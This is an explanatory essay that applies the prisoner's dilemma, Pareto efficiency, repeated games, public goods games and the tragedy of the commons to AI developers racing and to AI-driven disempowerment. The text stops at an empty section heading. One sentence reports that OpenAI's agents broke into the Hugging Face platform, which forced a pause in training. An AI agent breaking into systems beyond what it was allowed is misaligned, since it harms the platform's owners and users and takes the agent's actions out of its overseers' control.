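# The prisoner's dilemma, the tragedy of the commons and inefficient equilibria in arguments about AI-driven disempowerment

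## Games, equilibria and Pareto efficiency

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established the field in a 1944 book, and economists, biologists and political scientists have used it since. Three of its ideas recur in writing about artificial intelligence: the prisoner's dilemma, the tragedy of the commons, and the wider class of stable outcomes that everyone involved would swap for another. Writers use them to explain why companies race to build systems that the companies themselves call dangerous, and how AI-driven disempowerment could happen, meaning a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI systems take over work and decisions. Hardly anyone wants that, but in these models an unwanted result can still follow from choices that each make sense to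 whoever makes them.

### Two developers who would rather go slower

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies spoke together on a panel at Davos. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, and that this would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected very powerful systems in one to two years, said he wished he had Hassabis's timeline of five to ten. The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement binding both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He said "I think so", according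 to *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer.

Development then sped up. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company also said it expected that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, as systems across the industry began to help build their successors.

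"Both speed up" is a fair simplification for most of 2026, but there were exceptions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay at Anthropic in November. If the people in charge would prefer a slower pace, why didn't they choose one?

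### Reading a game off a table

In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players are the ones who make choices. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in a game played once is the choice that player makes. A payoff is a number that shows how a player ranks an outcome, based on everything that player cares about.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are invented.

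| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

For now only the order of the numbers matters. A's 4 could be 400, and A would still rank racing alone first, mutual slowing second, mutual racing third and slowing alone last. (Once players have to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other, the sizes of the gaps matter as well.)

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so A's best response is to race. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing, so A's best response is still to race. Because racing gives A more whatever B does, it is A's dominant strategy. The table is symmetric, so racing is B's dominant strategy too.

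A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players slow, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so this is not an equilibrium. If A races and B slows, B can move from 0 to 1 by racing, so this is not an equilibrium either, and the same is true with the roles reversed. If both race, a player who switches to slowing drops from 1 to 0, so both racing is the only equilibrium.

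A game can have an equilibrium even if no player has a dominant strategy. Drivers choosing a side of the road have no dominant strategy, because keeping left is best if the others keep left and keeping right is best if they keep right. This game has two equilibria in which everybody keeps to the same side, and both are fine. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided players may also choose at random with fixed odds. The concept therefore applies widely, and an equilibrium can be good or bad.

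Applying the table to Davos requires judgements about both the players and the payoffs. Amodei said he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work out their own competition, and he put the difficulty with rival states, so it isn't obvious that the players should be companies. The payoffs are harder to choose. Read literally, Anthropic's statement is that it would slow if the others did, but developer A in the table would race, because A does better by racing against a slowing rival. The statement may mean that Anthropic would accept an arrangement that bound everybody, which fits the table well. Or it may mean that Anthropic prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. In that case the payoff of 4 for racing alone should be below 3, mutual slowing becomes a second equilibrium, and the obstacle is that the developers lack assurance about each other. Transformer called the executives'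 position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow and none will do it alone. That is true in both versions of the game, but only the first is a prisoner's dilemma, and we can't tell from public statements which one the companies are in.

### Why a stable outcome can be worse for everyone

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement, and Pareto-inefficient otherwise. Moving from mutual racing to mutual slowing raises both developers' payoffs from 1 to 3, so mutual racing, the only equilibrium, is Pareto-inefficient.

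The bottom-right outcome can be both an equilibrium and inefficient because the two tests compare it with different cells. The equilibrium test considers only the cells that one player can reach while the other's choice stays fixed. From the bottom right, A can move only up and B can move only left, and either move lowers the mover's payoff by 1. The cell that both prefer is diagonally opposite, so they can reach it only if both change their choices. The efficiency test includes that cell because it compares the outcome with every feasible cell. The definition of equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out an outcome when a joint change would make everyone better off.

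Escaping the inefficient equilibrium therefore requires several players to change at once. In a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said that several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. In the table, this is the diagonal move, since neither player falls to 0 if both slow together. His essay also includes measures a company can take alone, such as Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but limits on the rate of progress needed industry-wide coordination and, in some forms, government support.

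Economists use the idea of an externality to explain why a stable outcome can be inefficient. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who chose it. When A switches from slowing to racing, A gains 1 and B loses 3, whether B was slowing (B falls from 3 to 0) or racing (from 4 to 1). A's payoff does not include B's loss, so the loss does not affect A's decision. The same is true of B's decision and A's loss. If both switch from slowing to racing, each gains 1 from its own racing and loses 3 from the other's, so each falls from 3 to 1.

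Someone who calls the AI race Pareto-inefficient claims both that a better outcome is feasible and that every player prefers it. Either claim can be disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disputes both claims about a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers should slow down enough to steer safely. If nobody could verify a mutual slowdown, the top-left cell would not be feasible, and the race, however unpleasant, would not be inefficient by this definition. Most of the disagreement about AI and coordination is about whether that outcome is feasible and what would make it so.

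Inefficiency can also result from mistakes. The blogger Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that every lab massively underinvests in safety work, that more of it would be "selfishly good" for each of them, and that the labs are therefore not on the Pareto frontier (the set of efficient outcomes). If he is right, this underinvestment is not an equilibrium, because a single lab could gain by investing more. The remedy is to persuade the labs of this. Persuasion would not change what developer A in the table does, because A already understands its situation.

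### What the payoffs contain

The payoffs in a game rank outcomes by whatever the player cares about, which need not be self-interest. Money is one such concern. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report published in The Times of Israel, lists profit motives, domestic competition and the contest between the United States and China among the obstacles to a slowdown. Fear also affects the payoffs, and it can favor either racing or slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a choice between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control. Fear of a rival's lead makes the 0 in the table worse, while fear of a disaster makes racing worse. Whether the fear of disaster is enough to change the order of the payoffs depends on who would suffer the disaster and whose racing brings it closer.

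A player's payoffs should also include any concern for the other player. Suppose the numbers in the table are profits in billions of dollars, and each developer values a dollar of the other's profit at half a dollar of its own. Against a slowing rival, slowing is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and racing is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against a racing rival, slowing is worth 0 + 2 = 2 and racing is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Slowing is therefore dominant, as it would be with any weight above one third on the other's profit. These developers were never in a prisoner's dilemma, because their payoffs were these weighted sums rather than their own profits alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs still have the required order after all altruism is included.

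Altruistic developers can easily face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose neither developer cares about profit, and each ranks outcomes only by how well humanity fares. Each also believes that it is the more careful of the two. A then thinks the world does best if A leads alone, next best if both slow, worse if both race, and worst if B leads alone. B thinks the same with the names reversed. These are the same rankings as in the table above. Caring about the world, unlike caring about the other player, doesn't remove the dilemma when the players disagree about which of them would lead more safely. Amodei's published reasons are somewhat similar. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with revenue, and he worries that a developer which abstains may simply leave AI to authoritarian powers. This doesn't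 show that his ranking matches developer A's, but it does mean that evidence of good intentions at AI companies is weak evidence that they can escape a race.

### Inefficient is not the same as unfair

Pareto efficiency does not depend on how equally payoffs are divided. Three of the four cells in the table are efficient, including the two in which one developer gets 4 and the other gets 0. No Pareto improvement on "A races, B slows" exists, because moving to any other cell would lower A's payoff. The only inefficient cell is the one where both race, even though both developers get the same payoff there.

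Pareto efficiency does not measure equality. If one person out of a hundred owns everything, and any transfer would leave that person worse off in their own view, the distribution is efficient. If two people could have had 50 each but both end up with 10, the distribution is equal but inefficient. Moving from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one can also make someone worse off. For example, if A and B are both racing and only B slows down, the new outcome is efficient, but B is worse off than before. The concept is deliberately limited so that economists can criticise an outcome without comparing one person's gain with another's loss. It therefore can't be used to judge a change that would make anyone worse off.

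Whether a change is a Pareto improvement also depends on who is counted as a player. In the table, both developers do better if both slow down. If we also count a patient waiting for a drug that faster AI would have found, mutual slowing is no longer a Pareto improvement, because the patient loses. Counting members of the public, who bear the danger of a careless race and have no say in it, strengthens the case for slowing, because the developers' payoffs may not include the public's losses. An agreement among companies can be efficient for the companies and bad for everyone else, as when companies fix prices and their customers pay more.

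Two complaints about disempowerment therefore need separate arguments. The first is that people may drift into a future that all of them, including those who profit from it, rank below another they could have had. This is a claim of inefficiency, which models of this kind are built to examine. The second is that a few owners of AI systems may end up with nearly all the wealth and influence while most people have next to none. That future could be Pareto efficient, because any change that helped the majority would make the owners worse off. Objecting to it requires a view about fairness or rights, and proving that the outcome is an equilibrium would only add a warning that it might last.

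## The prisoner's dilemma

The two developers in the previous section's table, each better off racing no matter what the other does, are in a prisoner's dilemma. A Google Scholar search for the game's name in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Most of this literature is about when players in this position would cooperate.

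### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked on military strategy, wanted to know whether people who play a game repeatedly learn to reach its Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play one game a hundred times in a row and to communicate only through their choices. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the payoffs, which were in cents. With modern labels for the choices, and Row's payoff first, they were:

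| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is dominant for both players. Defecting in every round would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents, while cooperating in every round would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. These totals imply that the players both cooperated in exactly 60 of the 100 rounds, and that Column cooperated in ten more rounds than Row. They give only a range for each man's own count, 60 to 75 rounds for Row and 70 to 85 for Column.

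According to a story by the economist Barkley Rosser that Econlib (2013) reprinted, the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end. The story is second-hand, but the same pattern is common in later experiments.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't generally play equilibrium strategies. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) suggests in its abstract that people start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. John Nash disagreed. In comments that Flood printed, Nash argued that the hundred rounds were a single long game, in which a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player's past choices. Defecting throughout was still the only exact equilibrium of that long game. But a pair of plans in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and always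 defects after that, came very close to being an equilibrium, and would be one if the game had no fixed end. Nash expected players to approximate these plans, with some aggression near the end. He was surprised by how much money the two players had failed to win: "One would have thought them more rational." He also proposed a better test, in which players would change opponents and learn nothing about past choices until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher thanked him but kept their interpretation.

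Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor, came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the usual telling, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and can convict both only of a minor offence. If both stay silent, each serves a year. If only one testifies against the other, he goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years, when they could have served one by staying silent. The handout from Tucker's talk did not contain the name "prisoner's dilemma", though many accounts credit him with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

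### The order of the payoffs

Game theorists define the prisoner's dilemma by the order of four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each if both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

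T > R > P > S.

The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the better reply to a cooperator because T > R (5 against 3) and the better reply to a defector because P > S (1 against 0), so it is the dominant strategy. The resulting equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient because R > P. Reversing one of these inequalities gives a different game: stag hunt if R > T, chicken if S > P, and deadlock if P > R.

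For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the numbers above, taking turns earns each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 they each get from cooperating. If T were 7, the average would be 3.5, which is more than they get from cooperating.

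### Four premises of the case for defecting

The argument that a player should defect rests on four premises:

1. The payoffs include everything the players care about.
2. Neither player's choice has any effect on the other's.
3. The players can't make an agreement that binds them.
4. They play once.

Because B's choice doesn't depend on A's, A can treat it as fixed but unknown and compare their own two payoffs in each column. Defecting gives A more in both. The payoffs include everything A cares about, so A prefers the larger one. With no contract and no next round, nothing outside the table can change the comparison, so A should defect. To reach this conclusion, A needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to believe that B is rational. Anyone who thinks A should cooperate has to reject a premise or explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

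Someone who objects "But I care about my partner" is saying that the payoffs are incomplete. If the players care enough about each other, they were never in a prisoner's dilemma, as with the two developers who valued each other's profits. How much is enough depends on the numbers. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating becomes dominant only if each player gives the other's payoff more than two thirds of the weight they give their own, which is twice the weight those developers needed. Experimenters constantly face the problem of incomplete payoffs, because they can set the prizes but not what people care about. A reader commenting on *The continued misuse of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* recalled playing a repeated version at a company team-building event, with five tables of eight colleagues. At four tables everybody cooperated in every round, including the last, while the fifth table got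 the rules wrong. Colleagues who have to work together the following week may well care about more than the prize.

Another group of objections concerns whether the players' choices are independent. Suppose A plays against an exact copy of A, in the same state and facing the same problem. The copy will decide whatever A decides, so the only possible outcomes are (3, 3) and (1, 1), and A can get the better one by cooperating. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people who aren't copies. He called a player superrational if the player is perfectly rational and also assumes that every other superrational player will reach the same answer to the same problem. Two such players know that their choices will match, so each makes the choice that is best if both make it, which is to cooperate. (If 2R were less than T + S, they would do better still by each cooperating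 with some probability below one.) Superrational players don't cooperate out of kindness, and they defect against ordinary rational players.

The copy need not be exact. Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability q, whichever choice A makes. A's expected payoff is then 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

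The orthodox reply is that the matching choices give A no reason to cooperate, because A's decision doesn't cause the copy's. Whatever the copy does, A gets more by defecting. Copies who reason this way end up with 1 each, while copies who cooperate end up with 3, but a copy that defected couldn't have got 3 by cooperating, because the other would still have defected. On this view, the calculation with q is mistaken because A's cooperation is evidence that B will cooperate but doesn't cause B to do so. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted you would choose. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because it considers only what a choice causes. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice indicates, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. Philosophers still disagree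 about which theory is right.

So the argument from copies leaves the second premise standing and attacks the step from "my choice has no effect on yours" to "I may ignore what my choice tells me about yours". Even someone who accepts it will find it hard to use on rival companies. Similar pressures can make two companies behave alike, but what matters for q is whether one company's decision to hold back, against those pressures, is strong evidence that the other is deciding the same. (Real twins do cooperate more with each other than strangers do, though apparently not because they reason in this way.)

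If A and B can talk beforehand, they will both promise to cooperate, but each will still gain by defecting when the time comes. Moving in turn doesn't help either. In the eighteenth century, David Hume illustrated this with two farmers: "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." If I help you today, you'll have your harvest in by tomorrow and no selfish reason to help me with mine. I can foresee that, so I don't help you, and we both lose part of our crops.

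An enforceable penalty can make cooperation the dominant strategy. If a court fines any defector 3 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, compared with 0. Any fine above 2 points would have the same effect, provided the players expect the court to detect the defection and collect. The verified joint stop that Anthropic described is an attempt to remove the premise that agreements can't be enforced, and programs that read each other's code before they choose are a more exotic one.

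### When the players meet again

The analysis changes most when the game is repeated, because a player who defects in one round may be punished in later ones. Suppose both players follow the plan Nash described, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round. Whether this plan sustains cooperation depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this as the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away has weight δ³, and so on.

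A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

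With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.5, cooperating is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, while at 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. The threat is also credible. Once someone has defected and both players expect defection from then on, defecting is each player's best response, so carrying out the punishment is in their own interest.

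In this formula, a larger temptation or a milder punishment raises the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, that minimum would be 2/3.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be another round, since a payoff with a probability of 0.5 adds as much to the expected total as a certain payoff given half the weight. Players who give the next round 90 percent of the weight of this one, but think there is only a 50 percent chance of playing it, have a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and will defect. A developer that expects someone to win the race permanently in the near future therefore has a low discount factor, even if its managers plan far ahead.

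The derivation assumes that each player sees a defection immediately and responds in the next round. If it takes k rounds to notice, the defector collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor then has to be at least 0.71 with a delay of two rounds, and at least 0.84 with four. Slow detection, like impatience, makes cooperation harder to sustain, which is why much of the argument about pacing AI development concerns whether one party could detect another's hidden training run.

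In laboratory games where a further round is always possible, people respond to these quantities, though less sharply than the formula suggests. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) summarises experiments in which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied the payoffs and the chance of another round. Players cooperated about 35 percent of the time on average, and 76 percent under more favourable payoffs. Experience didn't necessarily make them more cooperative.

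### A known last round

Grim trigger works because a player who defects always has future cooperation to lose. Suppose instead that both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This argument, called backward induction, implies that two rational players who know which round is last never cooperate. The same is true if they know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, even if the game will probably stop sooner.

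The logic is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows it, and so on through as many steps as there are rounds. Each must also keep believing this after seeing the other act irrationally. Even if A cooperates 50 times in a row, backward induction requires B to be certain that A will defect next time. If B suspects even slightly that A returns cooperation for cooperation, B may do better by cooperating until near the end, and a perfectly rational A may then do better by encouraging that suspicion. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues proved that a slight uncertainty of this kind allows equilibria in which both players cooperate until close to the last round.

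The payoffs also make the unravelling less compelling than it looks. If both players cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, each earns 99 × 3 + 1 = 298. A player who defects one round earlier earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300. At each further step of the induction, a player again gains 2 points by defecting one round before the other plans to, rather than in the same round, but both end up with 100 points instead of 298. The economist Roy Radner showed that long cooperation is stable if players are content to get within a small margin of their best possible average. Nash had made a similar point to Flood.

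Early experiments gave conflicting results. Luce and Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the game was repeated, but several researchers found little cooperation. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, defended the conjecture and attributed the conflict to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. In later studies, people played many ten-round games against changing opponents. Most cooperated at the start, but cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth. So players learn to anticipate the end of the game, but they don't apply that reasoning all the way back to the first round.

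Friedman and Oprea tested how much the speed of response affects cooperation. They paired students anonymously for periods that everyone knew would last exactly 60 seconds. In some sessions the students made a single choice for the whole period, in others they could change their choice in each of eight subperiods, and in others they could change it at any moment and saw their partner's current choice almost instantly. The payoffs and period length were the same in all three versions. Once behaviour had settled, pairs cooperated essentially never in the single-choice sessions, about 30 percent of the time with eight subperiods and nearly 80 percent of the time in the continuous version. In further sessions with 60 one-second subperiods, cooperation came close to the continuous level.

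Backward induction predicts zero cooperation in all of these games except perhaps the continuous one, which has no second-to-last moment to reason back from. A better explanation is that a defector gains almost nothing when the other player can respond within a second. This is encouraging for cooperation in general but less so for AI, because nobody can watch a rival's research as closely as those students could watch each other, and because the students were playing for only a few cents a point.

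### What repetition permits

With no known last round and enough patience, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns of play. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any pattern that gives each of them a long-run average payoff above the level the others could hold that player to, which in this game is P. The proof uses the same threat as before. The players follow the pattern, and if anyone departs from it, both defect for ever. Since each player gets more than P from the pattern, a patient player won't depart from it.

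Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 per round, qualifies. A pattern in which both cooperate one round in ten and defect in the rest also qualifies, though each averages only 1.2. The pattern can also be uneven. If A always cooperates and B cooperates every other round, A averages 1.5 and B averages 4. A accepts this because refusing would bring only 1 per round, and neither player can gain by breaking this pattern if the discount factor is 0.85 or more. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither can gain by cooperating with someone who always defects.

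The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but it doesn't predict whether they will. Two patient players can still be stuck at a payoff of 1 each because each correctly expects the other to defect. So the fact that AI developers will deal with each other for years shows that they could sustain restraint if it were established, but it doesn't explain how they would establish it or on whose terms.

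In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well in practice. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs and had every program play every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

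Later work has criticized tit for tat, especially the idea that it is the best strategy in general. How well any strategy does depends on which others are present. When other researchers restaged the tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the version closest to his own, and the two best entries were much more complicated. A strategy trained by machine learning would have beaten tit for tat in both original tournaments, but it is very hard to interpret, so its success does not support the idea that strategies benefit from being clear.

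A more serious weakness of tit for tat is that it handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. Over a long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average payoff to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both had tossed coins. More forgiving strategies do better when errors are rare. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. By the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it should do so one time in three with these payoffs (the entry's text gives 25 percent, which doesn't match its own formula). Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last choice after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. In evolutionary simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which successful strategies multiply, strategies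 close to this one dominated more than 90 percent of the populations that settled into cooperation. Axelrod's advice still roughly holds in that a player should be willing to cooperate and should respond to defection, but not so rigidly that one mistake leads to repeated retaliation.

### More than two players

AI development has more than two participants, and cooperation gets harder as their number grows. The standard many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma is the public goods game. Each of n players has 10 points and can keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. The game is a social dilemma if m is greater than 1 and less than n. If ten people play and m is 3, a contribution of 10 points becomes 30, and the contributor gets back 3 of them. Each contributor therefore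 loses 7 points by contributing, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends with 30 points if all contribute and only 10 if nobody does.

Suppose the game is repeated, and one player stops contributing for good. In the two-player game, the other player could retaliate by defecting, and all the harm from that fell on the first defector. In the public goods game, a player who retaliates by withholding 10 points lowers the defector's payoff by only 3 a round, which doesn't cancel the defector's gain of 7 a round at any discount factor. The retaliation also costs each of the other eight players, who never defected, 3 points a round. The next table shows how this changes as the group grows, with m still at 3. The last column gives the number of players who would have to stop contributing, from the next round on, to make the defection unprofitable for a player with a discount factor of 0.9.

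| Players | Gain per round from defecting | Loss per round from one retaliator | Retaliators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.03 | 370 |

In a group of four, one determined player can deter another. In a group of a hundred, retaliating alone achieves practically nothing.

The threat would still work if everyone retaliated together. When all the others stop contributing after a single defection, the discount factor needed is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is 0.26 for ten players and never rises above one third, however large the group. But this requires everyone to notice one defection among many and to give up a profitable arrangement over it, and it makes cooperation very fragile. If each player has a 1 percent chance of defecting by mistake in any round, a pair gets through the round without a mistake 98 percent of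 the time, ten players 90 percent of the time and a hundred players only 37 percent of the time. Cooperation won't last long if every lapse ends it, but overlooking lapses encourages deliberate defection, so large groups generally need a penalty aimed at the defector alone.

The harm a single defector can do also varies. In the ten-player game above, four contributors get 12 points each even if the other six contribute nothing and get 22 each. The four are still better off than if nobody had contributed, so they could reasonably go ahead without the others. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that in some dilemmas a lone defector can leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, if everyone in a lawless territory lays down their weapons except one person, that person can subjugate the rest. The two-player prisoner's dilemma always has this feature, because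 S is below P. Amodei worries that developers who abstain may leave AI to authoritarian powers, which would be defectors of this kind. If he is right, a coalition of most developers, which would be enough for a public good, could be worse for its members than no coalition.

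## The tragedy of the commons

In a tragedy of the commons, people take too much from a shared resource, whereas in a public goods game they contribute too little to one. A typical example is a fishing ground open to any boat, where each crew keeps its own catch but all the crews suffer as fish become scarcer. Economists call such a ground a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest.

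*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave the problem its name. Garrett Hardin, an American biologist worried about population growth, took his main example, a pasture open to all, from an 1833 pamphlet by the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd.

### Lloyd's two pastures

Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common are "so puny and stunted", in a passage that Simon Fairlie reprints in The Land (2009), a British magazine about land rights. He compared a farmer who adds cattle to his own field with one who adds them to a common. If the field has only just enough grass, the new cattle eat what the farmer's other cattle would have eaten, and he gains nothing. On a common, the new cattle eat grass that would have fed everybody's animals, and only a small part of it would have gone to his own.

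Lloyd's main subject, like Hardin's, was population. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, he argued against Thomas Malthus that parents had large families partly out of rational calculation. Children could earn wages when their parents were out of work, so he thought it foolhardy to preach restraint to the parents.

To compare the pastures numerically, suppose N people share a pasture. One of them grazes x animals, and all of them together graze X. Each animal earns its owner 12 − X, which falls as X rises because every additional animal leaves less grass for the others. The person with x animals therefore earns x(12 − X).

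A sole owner of the pasture would earn X(12 − X), which is highest at X = 6, where it is 36. A seventh animal would bring in 5 but lower the earnings from the other six by 1 each, a net loss of 1. Now suppose that two people, A and B, share the pasture and graze three animals each. If A adds a fourth, it brings in 5 and costs A only 3, because the rest of the damage falls on B. A gains 2 and B loses 3. With A's earnings first, the possibilities are:

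| | B grazes 3 | B grazes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A grazes 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| A grazes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since 20 > 18 > 16 > 15. But people who share a resource can usually choose any amount, not just one of two. A user who takes slightly more than x units gains 12 − X per added unit, but loses x per added unit because the earnings on each of the original x units fall by 1. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so x = 12 − X. If all N users are alike, then X = Nx, so each takes 12/(N + 1) and total use is 12N/(N + 1).

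| Users | Total use | Joint profit | Profit per user | Profit per user if total use were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The optimum stays at 6 no matter how many people share the pasture, but the equilibrium moves further from it as their number grows, because more of the damage from each animal falls on people other than its owner.

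When users can choose how much to take, none of them has a dominant strategy. In the group of five, if the other four hold to 1.2 each, their share of the optimum, the fifth does best by taking 3.6. If the others take 2 each, the best reply is 2, and if they take 12 in total, it is to take nothing. So when one user holds back, the others have a reason to take more. If one of the five permanently cuts their take from 2 to 1, the other four do best by raising theirs to 2.2 each. Their increases offset four fifths of the cut, so total use falls only from 10 to 9.8. The user who held back now earns 2.2 instead of 4, while each of the others earns 4.84.

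### Gordon's fishery

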